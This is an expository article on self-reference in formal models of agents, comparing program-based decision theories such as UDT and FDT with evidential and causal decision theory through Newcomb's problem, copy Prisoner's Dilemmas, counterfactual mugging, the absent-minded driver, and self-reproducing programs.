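# Self-reference in formal models of agents: programs compared with probabilistic and causal models

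## Background: an agent that appears in its own model

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among acts when the outcome depends partly on facts the agent does not know. The usual model has two separate parts, an agent that picks an act and a world that turns the act into an outcome, and it need not describe how the agent picks. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with a man playing a video game, which is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen. The player can consider the possible inputs and choose the best without thinking about himself, because he is not in the game. The paper contrasts him with a robot that lives inside the environment it is trying to improve. The robot's act is then one more fact about that environment, and an environment much larger than the robot may also contain copies of it.

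The separation between agent and world fails most clearly when the world contains a predictor that has forecast the agent's choice and acted on the forecast, or a copy of the agent that faces the same choice and reasons about it in the same way. An accurate model of such a world has to include the agent's choice, because other things in the world vary with it.

"Self-reference" covers two different situations here. In the first, a forecast or a choice depends on itself. Suppose a woman reads a forecast of what she will do tomorrow and always does the opposite. No forecast she reads can be correct. If she instead does whatever she reads, every forecast is correct, so accuracy alone does not determine which one to give. In the second situation, the same procedure runs in several places. Two pocket calculators of the same make give the same answer to the same sum even though they are not connected,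 and anyone who sees one display knows what is on the other. Nothing depends on itself here. The puzzle is how an agent should reason if it is, in effect, one of the calculators.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known decision problem involving a predictor, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it in print in 1969. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) describe a version in which a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor that was right in 99% of earlier cases has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted one-boxing.

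| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for one-boxing is that an agent who takes one box can expect to find the million in it, while an agent who takes both can expect to find the opaque box empty. The case for two-boxing is that the money is either there already or not, and in each column of the table, taking both boxes (the lower row) yields $1,000 more. Decision theorists say that an act *dominates* another when it does better in every state of the world, as two-boxing does here.

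The details of the set-up matter, and *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) specifies them. The prediction comes before the agent deliberates, and she has ample time to think again afterwards. The predictor is equally accurate for people who take one box and people who take two. Nothing the agent knows about herself should change her estimate of that accuracy, given her choice. This last condition excludes some versions of the problem, such as a game-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger that Neal discusses. In the story, an oracle who is right 99% of the time asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes. She can therefore work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses, and her choice gives her no further information about it. Neal argues that both boxes are in effect transparent,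 and that many one-boxers would also take both in such a case.

Writers agree less about how accurate the predictor must be. Nozick thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right, and presumed that everybody would take both boxes if it were 60% accurate. Neal doubts this. By the arithmetic below, the two arguments conflict at any accuracy above 50.05%.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma, with and without a copy

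In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or to defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* has the familiar story of two suspects in separate cells, where staying silent is cooperating and confessing is defecting. Here are suitable payoffs, with the agent's own first and higher numbers better:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
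|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 10, 10 | 0, 11 |
| Agent defects | 11, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting dominates, since it gives a player 11 rather than 10 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. The same is true for the other player, so if both follow dominance, each gets 1, when each could have had 10 if both had cooperated. This ordinary version need not involve self-reference, because the other player may be a stranger whose choice is one more unknown fact about the world.

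In the version MacDermott and colleagues use, the other player is a copy of the agent. The agent can see that they have identical source code and knows that they will therefore behave alike, but it can find out what they will do only by deciding. The only possible outcomes in the table are then mutual cooperation, which gives the agent 10, and mutual defection, which gives it 1. This seems a decisive reason to cooperate. Yet the agent's choice has no causal effect on the copy's, and if the copy is going to cooperate, the agent would get 11 by defecting. MacDermott and colleagues remark that people rarely meet exact copies of themselves, whereas others can duplicate or inspect an AI system's code or weights.

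Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are the same. In his version of the Prisoners' Dilemma, each prisoner can take a thousand dollars or leave it. Each also receives a million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his thousand, which nothing he does now can affect. Newcomb's problem differs only in that the million depends on a prediction that he will leave his own thousand. The prediction need not come before the choice, and nobody need even hold a belief about the choice. The puzzle requires only a process that is causally independent of the choice and tends to match it. Lewis's main example is simulation, in which someone builds a replica of the agent, puts it in a replica of the predicament, and sees what it does. The other prisoner is also a replica of the agent, though usually a poor one.

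The two lines of reasoning can conflict even when the predictive process is not very reliable. Lewis calculates that they conflict whenever the agent thinks its reliability is greater than (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. That threshold is 0.5005 for Newcomb's sums and 0.55 for the table above, where the other player's cooperation is worth 10 and one's own defection is worth 1. Lewis would defect, and take both boxes, however close the match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Hurley and Bermúdez for the opposing view that the two puzzles differ significantly. Still, a nearly perfect predictor does seem to amount to a copy, since Neal argues that only a simulation of the chooser's thoughts could predict that accurately.

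### Networks, interventions and two kinds of expected utility

Stating the rival arguments exactly takes some machinery. A *Bayesian network* is a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are variables, together with a probability distribution for each variable given its parents, the variables with arrows into it. The probability of any complete assignment of values is the product of these pieces:

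Pr(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Pr(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × Pr(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

"Without cycles" means that no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. In a causal Bayesian network, the arrows stand for direct causes, so the network also gives the results of *interventions*. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to the value x, overriding its usual causes. To compute its effect, one deletes the factor for X from the product and substitutes x for X in the other factors. This removes the arrows into X from the graph.

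*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) and *causal decision theory* (CDT) both recommend the act with the highest expected utility, an average of the utilities of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They differ over which probabilities to use. With a for an act, s for a state of the world and u for utility:

EDT: V(a) = Σₛ Pr(s | a) × u(a, s)

CDT: U(a) = Σₛ Pr(s | do(a)) × u(a, s)

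If the agent has observed something relevant, both formulas also condition on that observation. CDT has other formulations, such as Lewis's, which averages over hypotheses about how outcomes depend causally on the agent's acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains why the main versions agree in Newcomb's problem.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives an example in which EDT and CDT disagree even though there is no predictor. On 20% of days Cheryl has a potassium deficiency that she cannot detect. On those days she is 90% likely to eat a banana and 90% likely to get a migraine because of the deficiency; on other days each has a probability of 10%. Bananas do not cause migraines. A banana is worth 1 to her and a migraine is worth −20. Eating a banana is evidence of the deficiency, so the probability of a migraine is about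 0.65 if she eats one and 0.12 if she does not. EDT therefore scores eating at about −12 and abstaining at about −2.4, and recommends abstaining. Intervening on whether she eats the banana leaves the probability of a migraine at 0.26 either way, so CDT scores eating at −4.2 and abstaining at −5.2, and recommends eating. Many philosophers think that CDT gives the better advice here.

For Newcomb's problem, EDT takes its probabilities from the predictor's record:

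V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

To apply CDT, draw a network in which the agent's predisposition is a parent of both the act and the prediction, and the act and the prediction are the parents of the payoff. Observing the act gives information about the predisposition and so about the prediction. Setting the act by intervention erases the arrow from predisposition to act, and the information goes with it. Whatever probability p the agent gives to the million being there, p is the same for both acts:

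U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing for every p. The dilemma between exact copies works the same way. An EDT agent compares a payoff of 10 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, so it cooperates. If a CDT agent assigns probability q to its copy cooperating, it compares 10q for cooperating with 10q + 1 for defecting, so it defects.

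One-boxers point out that people who reason as they do nearly always leave with the million. Defenders of CDT answer that the problem rewards irrationality, and some add that it would be rational to become disposed to one-box beforehand, even though one-boxing is a mistake. EDT and CDT give Cheryl the same advice if she is sure that her choice is an intervention, because her model of the situation then has no arrow from potassium to bananas. So part of the disagreement is about how an agent should model its own act.

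### Programs, calls and policies

Besides using graphs, one can represent a world that contains the agent by writing both as programs. A *program* is a finite list of instructions for computing an output from an input. Its *source code* is the text of those instructions, which another program can take as input. A *call* is one place or occasion at which a program runs a given procedure, so a program that runs the same procedure twice makes two calls to it. A *program* *halts* on an input if it stops after finitely many steps. If it never halts, it never returns an output, and a program that must wait for that output never halts either.

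In a small example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent program chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, and a universe program calls the agent and returns the amount chosen. The choice is the value of a call in the universe's own code, unlike a button press in a video game, which comes from outside the game. A program for Newcomb's problem can call the agent procedure twice, once to make the prediction and once to make the choice.

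An *action* is a single output of the agent, such as taking one box. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each thing the agent might observe. In the standard Newcomb problem, the agent observes nothing that bears on the prediction, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing an action. If both boxes are transparent, there are two possible observations (a full second box or an empty one) and two actions for each, so there are four policies.

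The difference affects what a predictor can do. Neal mentions a participant who takes both boxes on seeing the million and only the second box on seeing that it is empty. A predictor that has to forecast this person's action, and fills the box accordingly, is bound to be wrong. MacDermott and colleagues describe a predictor that puts the million in if and only if it predicts that the agent would one-box *upon seeing it*. This prediction concerns one entry in the policy, so it has a definite correct answer for each of the four policies. Neal's participant would take both boxes on seeing the million, so the predictor leaves the second box empty. The participant then takes only that box, but the prediction is still correct because it was about what they would do on seeing the million.

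### A choice inside the model

A model represents the agent's own choice when the value of one of its variables, equations or calls is the act that the agent will actually take. An ordinary decision table lists the available acts in its rows but does not specify which one the agent will take. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* also requires the states heading the columns to be independent of the acts, which is hard to reconcile with a column headed "the predictor expected one-boxing". Influence diagrams, a standard kind of graph for decision problems, leave the probabilities at the decision node blank. MacDermott and colleagues fill them in, so their agent has a probability for its own act while it is still working out which act to perform.

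Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, encounters the resulting circularity in a structural equation model, a set of equations that each give one variable as a function of others and of outside noise. For an agent who follows EDT, the equation for the act A sets A to the value a that maximizes expected utility given A = a. The equation is supposed to determine A, but the expectation in it conditions on A as if A already had a value. Sjölander solves this by separating the agent's model from the reality it describes. The model exists first and causes the act, and once everyone has acted, the facts may turn out to match it. This seems right as a definition, but the agent still needs an accurate model of an act that the model itself helps cause. Demski and Garrabrant raise the remaining difficulty that the robot will perform only one act, so it is unclear what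 it means for that act to be better than the ones it does not perform.

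## One procedure called in several places

A robot that will perform only one act can still work out what would follow if its program returned a different one. Wei Dai built a decision theory on this idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm with source code S, which receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data and must return a string Y. The instruction to run S doesn't help choose Y, because the problem is to decide what S should be. Dai therefore compares what would follow if S returned Y on input X with what would follow if it returned Z.

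If S returns Y on input X, every program that calls S with X receives Y. Anyone who knows the rest of such a program can trace how its run would have differed if S had returned Z. Dai calls these differences the *computational consequences* of the choice. If a program calls S with X in ten places, returning Z instead of Y changes the result in all ten, whether or not any causal path connects them.

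The physical universe enters as one more program, the *world program*, which runs S somewhere inside it. An agent that does not know which program it lives in keeps a list of candidates, and has a utility function U over their *execution histories*, the full records of how they run. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the resulting rule as a formula. Let E be one possible list of histories, with one history for each program, and let M(X, Y, E) be the probability that the programs would run that way if the algorithm returned Y on input X. The algorithm returns the Y with the highest value of

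EU(X, Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E), summed over every possible E

Most of the difficulty is in M, which has to give probabilities for what programs will do before anyone has run them. Dai calls M a "mathematical intuition" and leaves open both how it works and how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. Neither gap matters much in small examples, because one can run the world program by hand.

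### Newcomb's problem and the copies as programs

In Newcomb's problem the agent observes nothing that bears on the prediction, so S needs no input. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, gives a short world program for it, which comes to this:

```
def newcomb():
    prediction = S()
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == "one box" else 0
    choice = S()
    return opaque if choice == "one box" else opaque + 1000
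```

To solve this version of Newcomb's problem, we replace both calls with the same constant and run the program. It returns 1,000,000 if the constant is "one box" and 1,000 if it is "both boxes". To model a predictor that is right 99% of the time, we make the program reverse the prediction in 1% of runs. The average payoffs then match the expected utilities calculated with EDT from the predictor's record.

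The dilemma between copies is shorter still. With the payoffs from the earlier table, it is:

```
def copies():
    return payoff(S(), S())
```

Cooperating in both places returns 10 and defecting in both returns 1.

CDT reaches its answers by editing only the call that makes the agent's own choice and holding the other fixed. In this representation, one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about how many calls an agent should treat as varying with its choice. A fairly strong reason to vary them all is that a deterministic procedure cannot return different outputs for the same input, so no choice of S makes the original program return 1,001,000. A two-boxer can accept this and still hold that the agent controls only the last call.

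Replacing every call works only if one can find the calls. A commenter under Slepnev's post proposed this method and asked what Slepnev's more elaborate algorithm, which searches for proofs, added to it. "Admittedly, not much," Slepnev replied, except when the world program runs other code that provably returns the same value as the agent. Dai had already allowed for this case under the name *logical consequences*. If S′ always gives the same output as S, choosing S's output also affects the programs that call S′, even if they never call S. The relation can be looser, as when S′ returns only the first bit of S's output or matches S on only some inputs.

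In the version of Newcomb's problem in Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), the predictor runs a program agent2(), which has different code from agent() but the same output. Someone who searches the world program for "agent()" finds only the final choice, replaces that, and wrongly concludes that taking both boxes pays more. Writing the problem as a function of the agent's action, world(action), leads to the same mistake because it shows the dependence through the final choice but hides the one through the prediction. Nesov recommends treating the world program as a constant, with no parameters, and working out from scratch how its output depends on the agent's. A world program might not contain the agent's own code, only other programs equivalent to it.

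### Deciding without updating: counterfactual mugging

A call with a given input can also matter in a run where the agent never receives that input. In *counterfactual mugging*, a reliable predictor, conventionally named Omega, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads. Dai's program, in slightly condensed form, starts the agent with $100:

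```
def mugging(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "heads" and S("heads") == "pay":
        balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "tails" and omega_predict(S, "heads") == "pay":
        balance = balance + 10000
    return balance
```

Suppose the prediction is accurate. If S("heads") is "pay", the balance is 0 after heads and 10,100 after tails, an average of 5,050. If S("heads") is "refuse", the balance is 100 either way. Paying can be worthwhile even if Omega is not very accurate. It costs 100 after heads and may gain 10,000 after tails, so it is worthwhile if choosing to pay raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

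An agent that follows EDT or CDT in the usual way first conditions on heads. The tails branch then has probability zero, paying leaves it with 0 and refusing leaves it with 100, so it refuses. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in the LessWrong wiki, points out that both kinds of agent would have wanted to commit themselves to paying if someone had asked early enough. An EDT agent would agree at any time before it learns how the coin fell. A CDT agent would agree only before Omega scans it to make the prediction, since after the scan nothing it does can affect the copy. (An agent that thinks it may itself be the copy inside Omega's prediction can have a reason to pay under either theory.)

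Dai's algorithm never conditions on its input, hence the name *updateless decision theory* (UDT). It chooses the output for "heads" by the consequences in every world program, including those where the coin lands tails. Its output can still depend on evidence, because it may return different things for different inputs. In another of Dai's examples, S must output the probability that the next ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls is red, and it gets a logarithmic score that rewards accurate probabilities. Its input is the list of balls already drawn. The rule that maximizes the average score over all possible orders is to give the share of red balls among those that remain, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 if the first ball was red. A Bayesian who updates on each draw would give the same probabilities. UDT and updating differ only when an output on one input matters in worlds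 where the agent receives another.

Critics think that this has unacceptable consequences. William MacAskill makes this objection to *functional decision theory* (FDT), a close relative of UDT proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe FDT as treating different implementations of one mathematical function as having the same result "for logical rather than causal reasons". In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), MacAskill imagines two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the taker slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. She erred once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right. FDT recommends taking Left, since an agent whose procedure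 returns "Left" almost never finds a bomb there. MacAskill holds that someone who knows exactly what each act will lead to should choose the one with the better outcome.

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, replied in comments on MacAskill's draft that the set-up makes this situation almost impossible for someone who takes Left. He compared the objection to a gambler taking a bet at superb odds, losing, and then complaining that betting was irrational.

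Another commenter asked what the simulation's input was. If the simulated Left box was empty, then an agent who sees a bomb is a call with a different input, and UDT lets her take Right. The problem is hard when the simulation's input also included a bomb. A selfish agent may then reason that if she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her, and if she is real, Left will kill her. UDT cannot express this selfish preference, because its utility function ranges over whole histories, and nothing in a history marks one instance as "me". The commenter seems about right that this is a real defect for human beings, who do appear to have such preferences, and much less of one for a machine whose designers choose its values.

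### The absent-minded driver

In counterfactual mugging the two relevant calls belong to different runs. In a case Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997, both calls can occur in the same run, and the first output determines whether the second call happens. A driver comes to a junction X, where he can exit for a payoff of 0 or drive on to a junction Y. At Y he can exit for a payoff of 4 or drive on for a payoff of 1. The junctions look alike, and he cannot remember whether he has already passed one.

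Before setting out, he can plan to drive on with probability p at any junction. He then gets the payoff of 1 with probability p² and the payoff of 4 with probability p(1 − p), so the plan is worth

V(p) = p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always driving on is worth 1 and always exiting is worth 0.

Now he is at a junction. On this plan he reaches X every time and Y two times in three, so three in five of his visits to junctions are visits to X, and 3/5 is a natural credence for being there. From X, the rest of the journey is worth 4p − 3p². From Y it is worth p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 3p. Weighting these by his credences gives

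3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

The maximum is at p = 1/3, where the value is 1.8, compared with 1.6 at p = 2/3. The driver has learned nothing he did not expect to learn, yet he seems to have a reason to change his plan. If he switches to p = 1/3 at every junction, he will average V(1/3) = 1 instead of 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein took this to be a genuine paradox.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), deny that there is any paradox or inconsistency. On their analysis, a driver at a junction decides only what to do there, and should hold what he does at the other junction fixed. Let q be the probability of driving on here, with the other junction at 2/3. If he is at X, driving on takes him to Y, where he can expect 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2, so his prospects are worth 2q. If he is at Y they are worth 4 − 3q. Together,

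3/5 × 2q + 2/5 × (4 − 3q) = 1.6

The q cancels, so he is indifferent between all values of q, including 2/3, and has no reason to depart from his plan. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a short companion piece, restates the result that the decision that is optimal when planning is also optimal when acting.

The two calculations vary different things. When p appears in both brackets, the driver changes both calls at once. Evaluating that change is sensible, but its value is V(p), which counts each journey once. Weighting by the credence of being at each junction counts a journey through both junctions twice. A commenter on Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009) shows that the error remains even if the credence changes with p, as it should, and equals 1/(1 + p). The weighted sum is then (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at about p = 0.53. Maximizing this sum would be right if the driver settled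 a separate bet at every junction, but the driver is paid only once, at the end.

We can calculate consistently by either varying every call and counting each journey once, or varying one call and weighting by credence. The two methods agree at 2/3, but the one-call method is a weaker guide to action. Suppose the driver has no way to randomize. If he expects to drive on at both junctions, he is equally likely to be at either, and exiting here is worth 2 on average against 1 for driving on. If he expects to exit at both, he must be at X, and driving on here would get him 4. Neither plan passes the one-call test, though driving on at both junctions is plainly better than exiting at both. In other problems, several plans pass the test but only one is best. Dai lists both defects and says that UDT amounts to planning ahead, since the agent can recompute the best plan at each junction and carry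 it out.

Later work mostly sides with Aumann and colleagues about the original case. Rabinowicz, in *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003), accepts that the driver's evaluation of his strategy changes on the road, but argues that the danger of his abandoning it is only apparent. But the agreement between planning and acting depends on how one describes the driver's information. Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, drops the assumption that the driver's states of information divide the junctions into separate groups, and constructs a variant in which the best plan is no longer optimal when he acts.

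Some of Dai's readers were uneasy that UDT gets the right answer without using the probability of being at X. One replied that there may be no such probability, because the driver reaches both junctions on some journeys, so "I am at X and not at Y" is not simply true or false of a whole journey.

### Choosing an output or choosing a policy

Dai's program for the driver gives each call its own random string, so that a deterministic S can return "exit" for any third of the strings and "drive on" for the rest. An algorithm that considers one input at a time has a problem here, because the value of exiting on one string depends on what the algorithm would do on all the others.

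The problem is clearer in an example that led Dai to revise the theory in 2010. Two copies of an agent receive different inputs, 1 and 2. Each returns A or B, and they win a prize only if their answers differ. The best answer for each copy therefore depends on what S returns on the other input. If each copy thinks the other is equally likely to return either letter, both letters look equally good, and if both copies break ties alphabetically, both return A and lose. They lose even though their information about the world program is correct. One could supply an M that happened to assign A to one input and B to the other, but that would be putting the solution in by hand.

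The revised version, UDT 1.1, evaluates whole policies. As McAllister sets it out, M now takes a mapping f from inputs to outputs in place of a single input and output, and the algorithm finds the f that maximizes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over every possible E

The procedure looks at its input X only after choosing a mapping f, and then returns f(X). The example has four possible mappings. "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" both win, and the other two lose. Since the choice of mapping does not depend on the input, both copies do the same calculation, and the same tie-breaking rule leads them to the same winning mapping. They then return different letters because each copy looks up the entry for its own input.

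Choosing each output separately can also go wrong when the copies should agree. The wiki entry describes an agent that sees a coin and then asks for either $10 or $20. Someone simulates what the agent would have asked for had the coin landed the other way, and the agent gets nothing unless the two answers match. If the original version, UDT 1.0, starts out expecting to ask for $10 on tails, then $10 is its best answer on heads, and the same holds in reverse. UDT 1.1 compares the four policies, worth $20, $10, $0 and $0, and always asks for $20. The one-call test from the driver's case would also accept the $10 result that UDT 1.0 can reach.

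The repair makes the search much larger. With two possible outputs, there are 2ⁿ policies for n inputs, which is more than a million for twenty inputs. The repair also doesn't help players who run different programs. A commenter on Dai's original post imagined two people who each write an AI to play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the code hidden from the other side. If neither programmer would cooperate with the other, it is hard to see why their programs should, even if both programs use UDT.

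### Which things run the same procedure?

The calls to S are explicit in a world program written for the purpose, but they are not labelled in people or machines. UDT and FDT both require knowing which events would vary with the agent's output, and several of the best-known objections concern this requirement.

One of them arises even inside mathematics. S has only one output on a given input, so supposing that it returns something else means supposing a mathematical falsehood, and in classical logic anything follows from a falsehood. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), objects that on this reading, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the second box would be empty but would also contain a million and a round square. MacAskill has a similar worry about imagining a world in which a simple sum comes out differently. Replacing calls with a constant avoids the difficulty because the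 edited program is consistent, though different from the original. But this method does not work for Nesov's agent2(), which contains no call to replace. The agent has to reason about what agent2() would return if S returned Y, which brings back the impossible supposition. Slepnev's proof search is one way to handle it.

Schwarz would prefer the agent to suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". This is an ordinary contingent claim, and he does not see why Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a mathematical one. The philosopher Alexander Kocurek goes further, arguing that the problem of impossible suppositions arises only under a strong assumption, which rarely holds for human agents but may hold for artificial ones.

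Schwarz also asks what to hold fixed. Suppose FDT outputs B for one problem and B′ for another. If we imagine that it output A for the first, does it still output B′ for the second? If not, an agent might choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. The answer is clear for world programs with explicit inputs, since changing S's output on "heads" leaves its output on "tails" alone. UDT 1.1 deliberately varies the outputs for all inputs and chooses the combination. It is much less clear which of a person's dispositions could change separately, since dispositions in different situations may have a common source.

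Schwarz's *Procreation* case shows how much can depend on who shares the procedure. A man is deciding whether to have children, and knows that they would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against children, he would probably not exist. He would rather exist in misery than not at all. Suppose a life without children is worth 10 to him, a life with them 2, and never existing 0. If he varies only his own call, he compares 10 with 2 and has no children. If he varies his father's call as well, he compares 0 with 2 and has them. Schwarz thinks the second answer is absurd, as most people would. A defender of FDT can doubt that any real father and son make the same call with the same input, since their memories alone would differ. That helps with real families, but Schwarz stipulates that the calls match, and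 in his case FDT does seem committed to the absurd answer.

Other predictors do not run anything like the agent's procedure. MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, and that the predictor goes by nationality. She might also go by the agent's past behaviour, or paint the transparent box the agent's favourite colour and predict that the agent will take it. A world program for these cases calls S only once, for the agent's choice. Changing the output of S does not change the prediction, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. MacAskill concludes that FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although the main reason for wanting such a theory was that it would recommend one-boxing.

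Demski is partly sympathetic and concedes that simple formal versions of FDT two-box more often than seems right, but he is not sure that one should one-box against so crude a predictor. He also thinks some connection may remain between the agent's choice and the prediction. For example, perhaps 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it influences how they reason about boxes. If a Scottish agent who read it had chosen differently, the others who read it might have too, which would have shifted the national average a little, though probably too little to change the prediction. MacAskill objects to the suggestion that FDT should just accept two-boxing here, because he thinks the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made its prediction. He is right about people who one-box because one-boxers end up rich, but the method is decisive for people who one-box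 because they take the prediction to be another instance of their own reasoning.

MacAskill adds that the boundary between a predictor and a mere regularity is too blurred for FDT's recommendation to depend on it. If a physical condition both inclined people to one-box and mechanically caused money to appear in the opaque box, FDT would take both boxes. If an agent instead inspected the condition and put in the money, FDT would presumably take only the opaque box. Between these cases are agents who only partly understand what they are doing, so at some point a tiny change has to reverse the recommendation. Demski replies that every theory of expected utility has such points, since an act worth 0.999 ranks below an act worth 1 and a small change can reverse the order.

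His comparison is not quite fair. Acts worth 0.999 and 1 are almost equally good, while MacAskill's switch takes one-boxing from $1,000 worse than two-boxing to $999,000 better. But this jump disappears if the agent is uncertain about the boundary. Suppose the agent assigns probability c to a perfect prediction that varies with its own output, and 1 − c to a prediction that stays fixed. One-boxing is better when c × 999,000 exceeds (1 − c) × 1,000, or when c > 0.001. At c = 0.001 the acts are equally good, as they are in Demski's example. So the objection works against an agent that always knows whether a process runs its procedure, but has little force against one that is unsure.

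Being unsure whether two processes run the same algorithm assumes that there is a fact about it, which MacAskill doubts. He describes a calculator from a foreign land that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary calculator doesn't. If the sign means the same thing in both places, the two machines compute different functions. If the foreign convention is the reverse of ours, they compute the same function and write the answers differently. MacAskill thinks that there are only two physical processes here, and that which algorithm each one runs depends on how somebody chooses to interpret it. If an agent and its predictor were related in the way the two calculators are, the agent would have to one-box on one interpretation and two-box on the other.

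Dai's wider notion of logical consequences handles this case fairly well. Someone who sees 7 on the ordinary calculator can infer that the foreign one shows −7, whatever anyone takes the sign to mean. Similarly, the agent in Newcomb's problem needs to know which state of the predictor's machine leads her to fill the box, and how that state varies with the agent's output. The agent can work this out without settling whether it and the machine are really running the same algorithm.

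MacAskill's broader point is harder to answer. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs an algorithm if some mapping takes its states to the algorithm's states, and such mappings are easy to find. Under one of them, some part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's procedure, and then supposing that the procedure had a different output would mean supposing that the economy was different too. Demski calls this one of the main obstacles to a satisfactory theory, and agrees that a successful account must not have that result. He suggests that judgements about which computations are related may be partly subjective, as a Bayesian's probabilities are. He also thinks we need an account of this kind for other purposes, such as saying which physical systems can suffer.

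One can at least exclude the economy, because a mapping that one could construct only after recording what the economy did is useless for inferring its behaviour from the agent's output. The rule about minus signs, by contrast, is known in advance and works for every sum. But this test is little help with two strangers who reason somewhat alike. None of these replies gives a way to calculate how much the choice of a poor replica, such as Lewis's ordinary fellow prisoner, varies with one's own.

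## Reading source code, simulation and infinite regress

Two strangers who reason somewhat alike cannot easily tell how correlated their choices are. Programs that can read each other's source code have an advantage, because a deterministic program's source code and input together determine its output. To look for copies of itself, a program needs its own source code as well as that of other programs. Most of the models below supply a program's own source code as an extra input, but a program can also produce it without being given it.

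### A program that rebuilds its own text

The obvious method fails. If a program stored a complete copy of its text between quotation marks, the program would be longer than the copy, so the copy could not be complete. The solution is to store part of the text and rebuild the rest. This Python program prints itself exactly:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template, and the second prints the template filled in with itself. Inside the template, `%r` marks a slot for quoted text, `\n` is a line break and `%%` is an ordinary percent sign. The output begins with `s = `, followed by the whole template in quotation marks. After the line break comes the second line, `print(s % s)`. The template describes everything in the program except the template itself, which the slot supplies. A programmer can add instructions that use the rebuilt text for any purpose,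 as long as the template includes them too.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved a general version in 1938. Let Q be any program that takes two inputs, a text and some further input x. By Kleene's *recursion theorem* there is a program P such that

P(x) = Q(text of P, x) for every x

The proof constructs P in three steps:

1. Write a routine fill(t, u) that takes the text t of a two-input program and returns the text of a one-input program, which runs t with u as its first input. The routine only edits text.
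2. Define a program D by D(t, x) = Q(fill(t, t), x).
3. Let d be the text of D, and let P be the program whose text is fill(d, d).

Running P on x means running D on d and x. By the definition of D, the result is Q(fill(d, d), x), where fill(d, d) is the text of P. The construction is not circular, because Q is defined before D, and D before P. In the self-printing program, Q returns its first input, `s` corresponds to d, and `s % s` corresponds to fill(d, d).

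Fortnow (2008) asked in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* whether Kleene's theorem could remove the need to give programs their own code. It can for the programs in this section. Oesterheld (2022) notes in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that his results also hold for programs that receive only the opponent's code and reproduce their own.

### The diagonal argument against predictors

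A program that can rebuild its own text can also pass that text to a predictor. Suppose that someone has written a program, `predictor`, that takes another program's text and returns a forecast of its output. We can then write:

```
def contrary():
    me = own_text()     # rebuilt as above
    if predictor(me) == "one box":
        return "both boxes"
    return "one box"
```

This program takes both boxes if the forecast is "one box", and one box if the forecast is "both boxes". If `predictor` never halts on this text, it gives no forecast, and `contrary` never halts either. This is a *diagonal argument*, in which the program does the same thing as the woman who reads a forecast and does the opposite. The same construction, applied to forecasts of whether a program will halt, proves that no program can decide in general which programs halt.

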